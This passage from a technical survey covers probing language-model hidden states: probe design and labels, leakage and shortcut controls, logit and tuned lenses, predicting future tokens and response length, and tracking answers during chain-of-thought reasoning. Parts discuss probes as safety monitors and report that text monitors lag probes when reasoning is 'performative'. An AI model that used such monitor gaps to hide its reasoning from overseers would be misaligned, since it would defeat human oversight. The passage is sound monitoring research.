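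$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{q\cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{q\cdot h_k}},\qquad p=\sigma\Big(w\cdot\sum_j\alpha_j h_j+b\Big)$$

If $q$ is zero, all the weights are equal and this is mean pooling. Suppose that in a 200-token response, one token has $w\cdot h=10$ and the others have 0. Mean pooling gives a score of 0.05. If $q\cdot h$ is 6 higher for that token than for the others, its weight is $e^6/(e^6+199)\approx0.67$ and the score is 6.7. In a 2,000-token response, the same token gets a weight of only 0.17, because the small weights on the other tokens add up.

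*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a version with $H$ heads. A small neural network first transforms each state into a vector $y_j$, and each head has its own query $q_h$ and value vector $v_h$:

$$f=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\sum_j e^{q_h\cdot y_j}\,(v_h\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q_h\cdot y_j}}$$

A monitor can keep a running total of each numerator and denominator and add one term to each after every new token, instead of recomputing these sums.

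Miftakhova and Zaytsev used attention probes on the prompt to predict whether a model would answer a question wrongly. On three question-answering datasets and five models, these probes beat mean-pooled linear probes by up to 0.23 AUROC. Some of that gap may come from the choice of layer, because the linear probes read the last layer and the middle layers were the most informative. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found little difference between the two kinds of probe on ordinary hidden states from responses. When each state was described by its distances to 600 reference points, attention probes did worse than mean-pooled ones, and in one comparison they did worse mainly on long responses.

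A researcher who wants to monitor every token should train the probe on every token. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), probes trained on the last token of each text performed worse when the maximum score over all tokens was used. States at earlier tokens have different averages and spreads from those at the last token, so a threshold that works at the end of a text may be wrong in the middle.

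### What to use as the label

Unlike part of speech, correctness is often a property of a whole response rather than a single token. If a model writes "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris and opened in 1925", only the year is wrong. Labeling every token "false" is reasonable if the probe is meant to predict whether the response will contain a mistake. It's a poor choice for finding the mistake, because it trains the probe to classify "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as false.

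Labelling single tokens by hand takes a lot of work. Klassert had another model repair each faulty program with as few edits as possible, ran the tests again, and marked the tokens that had changed. In a manual check of 100 samples, the resulting line labels matched the actual bugs in nearly 90 per cent of cases. The other labels can be wrong because a repair may rename variables or reorganise code that already worked.

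When a probe reads the prompt, a label taken from a single sampled response is noisy. Suppose a model, sampling at its usual temperature, answers a question wrongly 30 per cent of the time. The hidden state at the last prompt token is the same on every run, but the label is "wrong" on some runs and "right" on others. The probe can't predict which, because the response hasn't been sampled yet. If every question had an error rate of 30 per cent, even a probe that output exactly that rate would have an AUROC of 0.5.

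The error rate $r$ is a better target. Miftakhova and Zaytsev estimate it from $N=10$ sampled answers and train the probe's prediction $p$ to match the estimate $\hat r$:

$$\hat r=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}e_j,\qquad \mathcal L=-\big[\hat r\log p+(1-\hat r)\log(1-p)\big]$$

Here $e_j$ is 1 if answer $j$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. The standard deviation of $\hat r$ is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/N}$, so for $r=0.3$ it falls from 0.46 with one sample to 0.14 with ten. Labels from single samples are still right on average, so a probe could learn the same risks from them with enough prompts.

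Greedy answers don't have this advantage. If the right answer has probability 0.3 and seven wrong ones have 0.1 each, greedy decoding gives the right answer, but sampling gives a wrong one 70 per cent of the time. More prompts won't correct that mismatch. However, the greedy label is the appropriate one if users will only see greedy answers.

Replacing greedy labels with error rates raised AUROC for all five models on the SQuAD dataset. The smallest gain was from 0.852 to 0.857, and the largest was from 0.732 to 0.780. On HotpotQA, two models did not improve. Probes that read the finished answer did not improve consistently either, which makes sense because the label then concerns only that answer.

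### Whose text to use

The quickest way to get labelled data is to run the model on text that somebody else wrote, such as a list of true and false sentences. The probe then learns from the hidden states the model produces when reading text rather than generating it. When the model reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney", its hidden states may reflect that the sentence is false. If the model generates that sentence itself, it may do so because nothing in its computation marks Sydney as wrong. A probe trained on the list could miss these mistakes, though it might work well for checking documents that users supply.

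Hidden states can depend on which model wrote the text in other ways. Wang and colleagues ran text by OLMo3-7B, another open model, through Qwen3-14B. As they averaged over more tokens, alignment kept improving on Qwen's own text but improved and then declined on OLMo's. They suspect that the later tokens in OLMo's text contradicted what Qwen had learned. For example, OLMo placed Dublin's Poolbeg power station in Ontario. But OLMo's states aligned better on Qwen's text than on its own, so a model's own text doesn't always give the best alignment.

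The safest training data for a probe that will monitor responses are responses from the same model under the same settings. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) includes data of this kind, labelled by what the model did, such as producing a harmful answer. Collecting enough examples of rare behaviour is harder this way, and a new version of the model may require new data.

Researchers often save only the text during generation, then run the model over it again to get the hidden states. Klassert used different software for the two steps and found small but significant differences in token probabilities. The hidden states in the training data were therefore close to those in the original run, but not identical.

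### Tokens from one response on both sides of the split

Suppose a model generates one 200-token response to each of 100 prompts, and someone labels each response "correct" or "incorrect" by tossing a coin. Because the labels are random, a probe's accuracy on new responses should be 50 per cent. But states from the same response share features such as topic and style. In a simplified version, every state from response $k$ has a 1 in coordinate $k$ and 0 elsewhere, plus a little noise.

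The researcher shuffles all 20,000 states and keeps 20 per cent for testing. The training data then contains about 160 states from the same response as each test state. The probe learns a positive weight $w_k$ if response $k$ has the label "correct" and a negative one otherwise, and it classifies nearly every test state correctly. If the researcher instead holds out 20 whole responses, the weights on the coordinates for those responses are near zero and accuracy drops to 50 per cent. Real hidden states usually have a thousand or more dimensions, which is enough for a linear probe to memorise 100 responses.

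Holding out whole responses still leaves only 20 independent labels in the test set, so the standard error of the accuracy is about 11 percentage points. Treating the 4,000 test states as independent would give a standard error of 0.8 points, which could make a lucky result look conclusive.

Sampling several responses to one prompt causes the same trouble. If a model solves half of its problems 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time, a probe that only recognises the problem will be 90 per cent accurate if responses to each problem appear in both the training and test sets. Klassert sampled ten programs per problem and kept all ten in the same set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) likewise splits its data by question, because states from one reasoning trace are strongly correlated.

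Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang introduced them in 2019, and Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, describe how they work. Each word type receives a random label and keeps it wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always count as a verb. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

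$$\text{selectivity}=\text{score on the real task}-\text{score on the control task}$$

A probe with 95 per cent accuracy on parts of speech and 90 per cent on the control task has a selectivity of 5 points. A second probe, with 92 per cent and 60 per cent, has a selectivity of 32 points, which is better evidence that parts of speech are easy to read from the hidden states.

For labels on whole responses, the equivalent control gives each prompt a random label. If the data is properly split by prompt, the probe's accuracy on this control should be at chance, so higher accuracy is a sign of leakage.

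### Shortcuts in the prompt and the response

A control task can't reveal that a probe relies on length or topic, because its random labels are unrelated to either. In Klassert's data from LiveCodeBench, a set made up mostly of correct Qwen3-Coder programs averaged 121 tokens, with 12 per cent from hard problems, compared with 185 tokens and 42 per cent for a set of only incorrect programs. A probe could therefore get many predictions right by estimating program length or problem difficulty, even for problems it had never seen. Klassert studied only hidden states, so it's unclear how much of the AUROC of 0.90 depends on these cues.

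A probe can be compared with a second predictor that is given the visible text, or just its length. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) made this comparison in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* for models that wrote conclusions to logical arguments. Their baseline used ten features of the written answer, including its length and whether it looked complete. With labels from two language-model judges, the baseline scored 0.947 for a 4-billion-parameter model, while the hidden-state probe scored 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so the failures were visible in the answers. At the position before the answer, four features related to problem difficulty also beat every hidden-state probe on new data.

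Labels can also give a probe a shortcut. Villuri and colleagues first counted an answer as correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference. This label depends partly on wording, so a probe can use any representation of wording to help predict it. The probes' scores held up on new data, even though the probes had partly learned the labelling rule. When judges labelled the answers more strictly, the share counted as correct fell from 15.7 to 5.5 per cent.

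Other comparisons have also favoured the text. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt, a margin within the noise. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) looked for unsupported tokens in text by Mistral-7B. Features from outside the model scored 0.770 to 0.833, while a linear probe scored 0.543 to 0.574. The probe may have scored low because its input combined four layers into 16,384 numbers.

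Villuri and colleagues changed the task so that the written answer would not reveal the label. The model read premises and a supplied conclusion, then answered YES or NO. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 examples and was wrong on half of them, so its answers contained no information about validity. A probe still scored 0.964 on logical structures absent from its training data, while a word-overlap baseline scored 0.759.

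A probe still scored 0.817 with the premises removed from the model's input, leaving only the conclusion, partly because many false conclusions were negated sentences that sounded implausible. The best evidence that the probe used the premises comes from false conclusions that kept the same words but swapped who did what. On these, it scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. Without a probe, the difference between the model's logits for YES and NO scored 0.887 on the full task, so most of the information was already in the output scores. However, the model favoured YES so strongly that it never answered NO.

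Probing tokens after the answer can give misleading results. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) uses probes to test whether a model saw a benchmark during training, and applies them only to the text before the answer. After the correct answer, the hidden state may reflect how well the model knew it. The probe would then detect good performance on the benchmark, which is what the researcher was trying to explain. Token position can also mislead, because if all the false statements in a dataset come near the end of a response, a probe can find them by tracking position.

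Testing a probe on a new dataset keeps it from relying on shortcuts specific to the old one. For Qwen3-Coder, the best probes trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.824 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.903 for probes trained on LiveCodeBench. Probes trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.648 on BigCodeBench, compared with 0.684 for probes trained on BigCodeBench. The probes learned something that both benchmarks share, but this could again be problem difficulty.

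### Can a hidden state contain more than the text?

There is a more basic objection to treating probe accuracy as evidence of what a model represents. A hidden state $h$ is a fixed function of the text $x$ that the model has read so far. For any property $Z$ of that text, information theory gives

$$I(Z;h)\le I(Z;x)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The same limit applied to the image classifier that Alain and Bengio probed. If one can reconstruct the text from the hidden states, they contain exactly as much information about $Z$ as the text does, whatever the model has learned. Braun credits Voita and Titov, and Pimentel and colleagues, with the related point that a powerful enough probe can recover any property computable from the input. High accuracy could then show only that the probe had learned the task.

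The usual reply, as with the image classifier, is that probes measure how accessible the information is. Villuri and colleagues cite a formal version of this idea, V-information, which counts only what a limited family of predictors $\mathcal V$, such as linear ones, can extract:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to Z)=\min_{c}\,\mathbb E[-\log c(Z)]-\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\,\mathbb E[-\log f(Z\mid h)]$$

The first term is the loss of the best prediction $c$ that ignores $h$, and the second is the loss of the best allowed predictor that uses $h$. Suppose the text contains two random bits, and $Z$ is 1 when they differ. The bits determine $Z$, but a linear predictor can do no better than guess, so it extracts zero bits. If a layer computes whether the two bits differ and stores the result in one coordinate, a linear probe extracts one bit. Ordinary mutual information is one bit both before and after this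 computation.

In the YES-or-NO task, the probe's score was at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and about 0.95 by layer 16, so the layers in between made validity much easier to extract. How much easier depends on $\mathcal V$, the family of allowed probes. A neural network probe could extract the difference between the two bits from the original text, so a researcher using one would see no gain from the extra layers.

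The same reasoning limits what text-only baselines can show. A strong enough text-only predictor could in principle match any probe, so beating a word-overlap score doesn't prove that the hidden states contain information missing from the text. But whether a particular model will answer a question correctly also depends on its weights, which a text-only predictor has no access to. Such a predictor would need many labelled examples to learn which questions that model answers correctly, while a probe on hidden states may need only a few.

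A researcher can also measure what hidden states add to known features by training one predictor on the features alone and another on the features and hidden states together. In the Mistral-7B study, adding hidden states lowered the scores to between 0.748 and 0.793. More information can't make an ideal predictor worse, so the scores fell because it is difficult to learn from so many extra inputs.

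A probe for parts of speech may succeed because the hidden state identifies the word, and many words have only one part of speech. To separate these effects, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, predict the hidden state from word meaning, grammar and other features together, then leave out one group of features and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. Lexical and grammatical features each contributed information that the other did not. They tested BERT and speech models rather than text generators.

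## Reading future output from current hidden states

Probes can predict properties of text that the model hasn't written yet, such as the word after next or the length of the whole response, as well as properties of text it has already read, such as parts of speech. Their predictions about future text are often much better than guessing. But a hidden state can help predict later text without containing anything like a plan, so the probes' success isn't enough to support some researchers' conclusion that language models plan their responses.

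### Next-token scores from every layer

Because each layer adds an update to the hidden state, the next-token logits depend on the state $h_\ell$ at any layer $\ell$ plus the updates still to come:

$$z=\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell+\sum_{k\ge\ell}F_k(h_k)\Big]W_U$$

Here $F_k$ is the update from layer $k$, LayerNorm rescales the vector, and $W_U$ contains the output vectors of the vocabulary tokens. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, leaves out the sum:

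$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

The logit lens decodes an intermediate hidden state as if it were the final one. It requires no training and gives a next-token distribution for every layer. On GPT-2, these distributions move fairly steadily towards the model's final prediction.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens works badly on several other models. On a sample passage, it gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the last token the model had read.

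The lens also gives some tokens too much probability regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the lens's probabilities over many positions and comparing the averages with those of the final layer. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits, even though one model is about 75 times the size of the other.

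Part of the bias arises because the omitted updates don't average to zero. Suppose the later layers usually lower the logit of "the" by 5. The logit lens misses this correction, so it predicts "the" far too often. Layers can also represent the same information along different directions, and $W_U$ fits only the directions of the top layer. The tuned lens corrects both problems with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

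$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

The vector stands in for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix converts the layer's directions into those of the top layer. Belrose and colleagues froze the model and trained the vector and matrix to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final one. Because the target is the model's own prediction and not the actual next word, training does not push the lens to learn things about language that the model hasn't learned.

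On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the text better. The hidden-state directions it relied on most also tended to have a large effect on the model's own output when removed.

A good prediction from the tuned lens at layer 5 doesn't mean that the model had computed its answer by then. Before the first layer, the hidden state contains only the current token and its position. A lens trained there can learn that "York" often follows "New", and it will predict "York" even though attention hasn't yet added information from earlier tokens.

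### Later tokens from a single state

Both lenses predict the model's next token. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun et al., 2023) asks whether a single hidden state also contains information about later tokens. The paper uses GPT-J-6B, which continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to produce "New", but it might also contain information about "York".

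The researchers first trained linear models to predict the later tokens from this one state. They also tried transplanting the state into an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". As GPT-J read that prompt, they replaced the hidden state at its last token with the one from "in", at the same layer. If GPT-J then continued with "New York City", the transplanted state must have carried the necessary information. In the most successful version, they replaced the words of the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained to make the continuation match the original.

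At the best layers, in the middle of the network, this version's top prediction for a later token matched GPT-J's own output just over 48 per cent of the time. This figure measures agreement with GPT-J, whether or not GPT-J was right about the later text. A baseline that used only counts of adjacent tokens reached 20.1 per cent for the token after next. The 1,000 test positions were easier than average because the researchers used only those where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly.

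Accuracy depended heavily on GPT-J's confidence. For the token after next, accuracy was 26 per cent when GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 0.3, and 95 per cent when that probability was above 0.9. Much of the success may therefore come from names and set phrases, where one word almost determines the next.

The linear models did considerably worse than the trained prompt, but the trained prompt also had two kinds of help that they lacked. GPT-J had the word "New" as well as the transplanted state when it predicted "York". The layers above the transplant could also process the state further. If the state contained only the fact that the text was about Madison Square Garden, those layers might have recalled the city from that fact. The transplant therefore shows that the state contained enough information for GPT-J to continue the text, but not that GPT-J had already computed "York"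 at the word "in".

Next-token training doesn't guarantee that any single state summarises what comes next. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that attention lets later positions look up earlier tokens directly, so the model doesn't have to store everything relevant to the future in each state.

### Properties of a response before it begins

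Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tried to predict properties of a whole response from the hidden states of its prompt. They chose six properties:

| Property | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Length in tokens | answer an ordinary request |
| Number of reasoning steps | solve a mathematics problem step by step |
| Choice of animal | continue a story by introducing an animal character |
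| Multiple-choice answer | explain briefly, then choose |
| Whether the answer is correct | analyse a difficult question, then choose |
| Whether the model's view of a statement matches the facts | discuss the statement, then agree or disagree |

The probes were neural networks with one hidden layer of between 1 and 1,024 units. The responses came from four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions, all using greedy decoding. The predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones in the tuned models, and more weakly but still positively in the base models. On the other four properties, the probes beat random guessing for both kinds of model. They needed at most 128 hidden units, and often far fewer.

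Dong and colleagues also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, for example training on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and testing on the harder problems of MATH. Scores fell but stayed above the baseline. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of their response as soon as they have processed the prompt.

The study compared the probes with random guessing and, for response length, with the models' own estimates, which were much less accurate than the probes. But for many of the prompts, the output is easy to guess from the text alone. In one question, Sammy wanted to go where the people were, and the options for where he might go include "race track", "the desert" and "populated areas". A reader can guess that a competent model will choose "populated areas" after its explanation. Testing on a second dataset doesn't remove this problem, because harder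 questions tend to need more steps in both GSM8K and MATH. The study lacks a text-only baseline, which would have shown how much the hidden states added.

The researchers also tested the probes that predict the animal in a story and the correctness of medical answers at several points during the response. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model starts with an overall plan, then concentrates on local wording, and finally returns to the plan.

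The fall may have occurred simply because Dong and colleagues reused the probes they had trained on the prompt instead of training new ones for each position. Like the probes trained only on the last token of a text, these can do badly at other positions even if the information is still present. The later rise may come from the text already written rather than from a plan. In one story the model wrote "a chatty parrot", and once it has written "a chatty", a parrot is a better guess than a horse. Training a separate probe at each position, and comparing it with a predictor that reads the same text, would help to distinguish these explanations.

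### The number of tokens left

Response length is a convenient property to study because the correct answer is easy to count. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, used purely linear probes to predict it for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One probe reads the last prompt token and predicts the length of the whole response. The baseline is the best constant guess, which is the median length. The table gives the average error in tokens for Llama-3.1-8B on five of the seven datasets:

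| Dataset | Constant guess | Probe on the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 150.18 | 5.27 |
| Count | 150.17 | 29.73 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 58.66 | 42.29 |
| TriviaQA (short questions) | 57.86 | 44.20 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 204.21 | 117.19 |

The error of 5.27 tokens is less impressive than it looks, because a Countdown prompt asks the model to count down from a number between 0 and 300 and output nothing else. A short program could find the number in the prompt and work out the length. The constant guess does badly because the lengths vary so much. If they are spread evenly between almost zero and 600 tokens, a guess in the middle will miss by 150 on average.

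Probes trained on the counting tasks also rarely worked on other datasets. Across the three models, they beat the constant guess in 2 of 28 such tests, both times when trained on Count and tested on Countdown. Probes trained on ordinary questions and problems succeeded in 29 of 44. The counting probes had probably learned to read the target number rather than a general signal for length.

GSM8K is a better test because its prompts don't state the response length. Merzouk and colleagues fit a regression using only the prompt's length and words. Its error was 50.5 tokens, about half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess. They also sampled ten new responses to each test prompt. On average, a response's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens. A predictor that uses only the prompt can't do much better than this, because the same prompt leads to responses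 of different lengths. The probe's error of 42.3 tokens is fairly close to that limit, and a stronger text-only predictor might also come close.

A second probe reads every token of the response and predicts how many remain. On GSM8K its average error was 36.6 tokens, compared with 44.0 for starting with the estimate made from the prompt and subtracting one at each token. The probe beat this countdown by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, so using hidden states from the response often improves on the initial estimate.

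As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on shuffled counts. In that run, the probe trained on the real counts had an error of 34.5 tokens. The error was 66.5 when they shuffled the counts across responses and 67.6 when they shuffled them within each response, close to the 70.2 from always guessing the same number. The probe can't have achieved its accuracy by fitting arbitrary labels. But like other control tasks, this one can't show whether the probe relies on shortcuts in the text, such as the phrase "Therefore, the answer is", which usually comes near the end of a response.

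The same doubt applies to a result on Qwen3-4B. When the model wrote "Wait", usually a sign that it was about to reconsider, the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average. The estimate fell by about 1 token at comparable positions without the word. The model may have represented that more work lay ahead, or the probe may have learned that a lot of text tends to follow the word "Wait". Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish these explanations.

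They also added the probe's direction to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 24 while it solved GSM8K problems. The average response was 227 tokens without this change, and as short as 155 or as long as 283 with it, depending on the sign and strength. They didn't test random directions of the same size, so the effect may not be specific to the probe's direction. The experiment also doesn't show that the model uses this direction without the intervention. The researchers avoid the word "plan" when describing their own results.

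### How far ahead the information reaches

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how far ahead a model plans without training a probe for each property. They train an encoder to compress a block of hidden states, such as all those over the prefix, into one of a fixed number of codes. They also train a decoder to reconstruct the states from the code, so the encoder learns to keep their main features. They then count how often each prefix code occurs with each code for a later part of the text, and use these counts to calculate the mutual information between the prefix codes and the later codes.

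Suppose the prefix and the later text each have two equally common codes. If the codes match in 80 per cent of texts, they share about 0.28 bits of information, and if they match in half, they share none. These values depend on the number of codes and on what the compression discards, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare them only within the same experiment.

They applied the method to artificial grammars, path-finding tasks and ordinary text. The states before the output shared information with tokens beyond the next one when a task required the model to look ahead, but mostly with the next token when local syntax determined the text. Training a model to predict several tokens at once only modestly reduced its bias toward the next token.

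The hidden states also retained information about correct continuations that the model didn't use, which is called branch awareness. The researchers treat this as a sign of good planning, since a planner has to compare alternatives. But a path-finding prompt also describes the alternative routes, so a hidden state could contain information about an unused route because it contains part of the map, even if the model never evaluated that route.

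### Predictable, readable and computed for later use

When someone says that a hidden state "encodes" the length of a response, they could mean any of three things:

- One can predict the length from the prompt.
- A simple probe can read the length from the hidden state.
- The model computed the length in order to use it later.

A probe can predict the length of a response even if the model doesn't compute that length in advance. For example, when a prompt ends with "Answer in one word", any reader can predict the length, and a probe trained on many such prompts would do well too. But the model can just write a word, after which the instruction, still in its context, makes the end marker likely.

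With greedy decoding, the prompt determines the whole response, so in principle every property of the response can be predicted from the prompt. Some properties may be hard to predict in practice, but length often isn't. Merzouk and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small separate model predicted response lengths from the prompt alone.

A property can also be equally predictable from the prompt in two tasks but harder to read from the hidden states in one of them. In the Count task, the model counts up to a number instead of down from it. The prompt determines the length as completely as in Countdown, yet the probe's error on Llama-3.1-8B was almost six times as large. The difference must lie in how the model represents the prompt. This is a finding about the model's hidden states, and it doesn't establish whether later computation uses the length.

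### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Training can lead a model to compute something for later use even though its task at each position is only to predict the next token. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, trace this to the gradient. Let $\ell_j$ be the error of the prediction at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the model's weights as used at position $i$. The same weights serve every position, so training adds up all their effects:

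$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve the prediction at the current position. The terms with $j>i$ reinforce computation at position $i$ that helps later predictions, since later positions can use its results through attention.

Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations for hidden states that predict later text. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help later, even though it doesn't help the current prediction. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps the current prediction, and the same information happens to help later. For instance, recognising that a text is a recipe helps predict both the next word and the one twenty words later. A probe could succeed equally well in either case.

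To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues train a second model without the terms for $j>i$. They call it myopic because its training does not reward preparing for later positions. Later positions can still read earlier states, so the model can still benefit from breadcrumbs. The myopia gap, which is the difference in error between the myopic model and an ordinary one, measures how much pre-caching helps.

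They first built an artificial task in which pre-caching should help a lot. At each position the model reads a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is off, the model just copies the current number. When it is on, the model needs the sines of the ten previous numbers. The sine of the current number never helps with the current output, but computing it straight away saves the model from computing ten sines at once later. The errors below are divided by $p$, and a model that always outputs zero scores 1.26:

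| Training | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.3$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models solved the task, and the myopic ones largely failed. Linear probes recovered $\sin(10x_n)$ from the ordinary model's state after the first of its two layers. The probes can't have computed the sine themselves, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear correlation. So they recovered a value that the model had computed for later use. The model computed the sine even at $p=0.01$, where there is a 90 per cent chance that none of the next ten positions will use it.

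The evidence for pre-caching was weaker in ordinary language. Myopic training reduced performance much less for GPT-2, so breadcrumbs explain most of what its states contain about later text. The reduction was no longer negligible for Pythia 2.8B. Both models are small by current standards, and the trend suggests that pre-caching matters more in larger ones. However, a small performance gap only shows that some model could do about as well without pre-caching, which doesn't establish how a particular model works.

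The claim that a model pre-caches is also weaker than the claim that it plans. The artificial model stores the sine of every number it reads, whether or not a later computation will use it, and it never chooses between possible future outputs.

### Standards for claims about unchosen futures

A plan in the stronger sense might include options that the model considered and rejected. These never appear in the output, so they are especially hard to study. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, separates three claims about them: that the hidden states contain information about a possible future, that the model actively constructed it, and that it influenced the choice. Each needs its own evidence. For the claim about content alone, Sion sets five requirements:

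1. The researcher defines the future property precisely.
2. The measurement comes from a stated position before the output.
3. The signal changes when the researcher changes the alternative future.
4. Controls show that the probe didn't reconstruct the property from the prompt, the choice or the list of candidates.
5. The probe passes tests on properties known to be present, works on new data and has enough statistical power.

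Dong and colleagues' study meets the first two but lacks the controls in the fourth. Merzouk and colleagues did test what the prompt's wording reveals, and it accounted for half of the improvement on GSM8K.

Sion's own experiments show how easily such a study can go wrong. Gemma-4-31B received the rules of a small maze, with rewards at the ends of two routes, and chose route A or B. A probe on the hidden state just before the answer had to identify a place on the route the model did not choose. The original target was the end of that route, but in 300 pilot mazes it always had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a program could have found it by comparing the rewards.

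Sion replaced the target with the second place along the unchosen route and counted a success only if the probe was right in both of two related mazes. The probe succeeded in 2.0 per cent of 293 pairs, about chance, while a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice succeeded in 19.5 per cent. The probe also couldn't identify places that the prompt mentioned explicitly, because it represented each candidate by its word embeddings without context, so its failure doesn't show that the information was absent.

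A new probe that used hidden states instead of those embeddings succeeded in about 69 per cent of pairs on the development data. But only two places were two steps from the start, one on each route. Sion therefore tried elimination, identifying the place on the chosen route and picking the other. This succeeded in 82 per cent of pairs, so the new probe may have used no information about the unchosen route.

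In the final design, the unchosen route forks. One branch leads to a reward and the other to a dead end, and changing two rules swaps them. The model's choice stays the same, and so do the hidden states for the two candidate places, because those places appear in the prompt before the changed rules. A decoder that uses only the choice and those states must give the same answer in both versions, so it can't be right more than half the time.

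The probe, which also read the state before the answer, was right about the unchosen route 52.1 per cent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. It identified the continuation of the chosen route 75.6 per cent of the time, so it could read some information about routes. When the changed rules came before the candidate places in the prompt, accuracy for the unchosen route rose to 70.3 per cent. The states for those places could then contain the result of reading the rules, so the higher accuracy may not mean that the model explored the route as it chose.

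These last results are exploratory and come from one model on one kind of maze, so they don't show that Gemma never represents the route it rejects. Even a positive result would have supported only the claim about content. To test whether the model constructs the future step by step, Sion proposes varying how much search the task requires and measuring how the hidden states change, but did not run this experiment. Sion also did not test whether the future influences the choice, which would require altering the model's representation of the future and seeing whether the choice changes, as others have done with rhyme words in poetry.

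## Tracking answers and errors while the model writes

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers a multiple-choice question, but the answer is only one of four letters, so it is an easier future output to study than a route through a maze. At any point in the chain of thought, a researcher can use a probe to predict the letter from the hidden states and compare the prediction with the model's final answer. Other probes are trained to predict whether an answer, or a name in the middle of a long response, is correct.

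### Three readings of an unfinished chain of thought

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to predict a model's final answer from part of its chain of thought. They studied two open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions.

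The first method is an attention probe, which uses all the hidden states up to the chosen point. The second is forced answering, in which the researchers cut off the reasoning, write the start of the answer for the model, and compare the probabilities it assigns to the four letters. The third is a monitor, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text so far and predicts which letter the model will give. The target is always the model's final answer, even if it is wrong.

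On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor needed much more text. On GPQA, all three started lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident but its text doesn't reveal this. To quantify the gap, they fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the reasoning and compared the slopes:

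| Model and questions | Probe and monitor, difference in slope | Forced answer and monitor, difference in slope |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Averaged over the whole chain of thought, a slope is roughly the final accuracy minus the starting accuracy. If the probe goes from 0.80 to 0.98 and the monitor from 0.35 to 0.97, the slopes are 0.18 and 0.62, and the difference is 0.44. A large difference therefore usually means the probe had a big lead and the monitor caught up. A difference near zero means only that both improved at about the same rate, as they would if the probe stayed 30 points ahead throughout. R1's difference of 0.012 on GPQA would be weak evidence by itself, but its accuracy curves are also closer together on GPQA than on MMLU. The contrast between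 the two sets of questions is much weaker for GPT-OSS.
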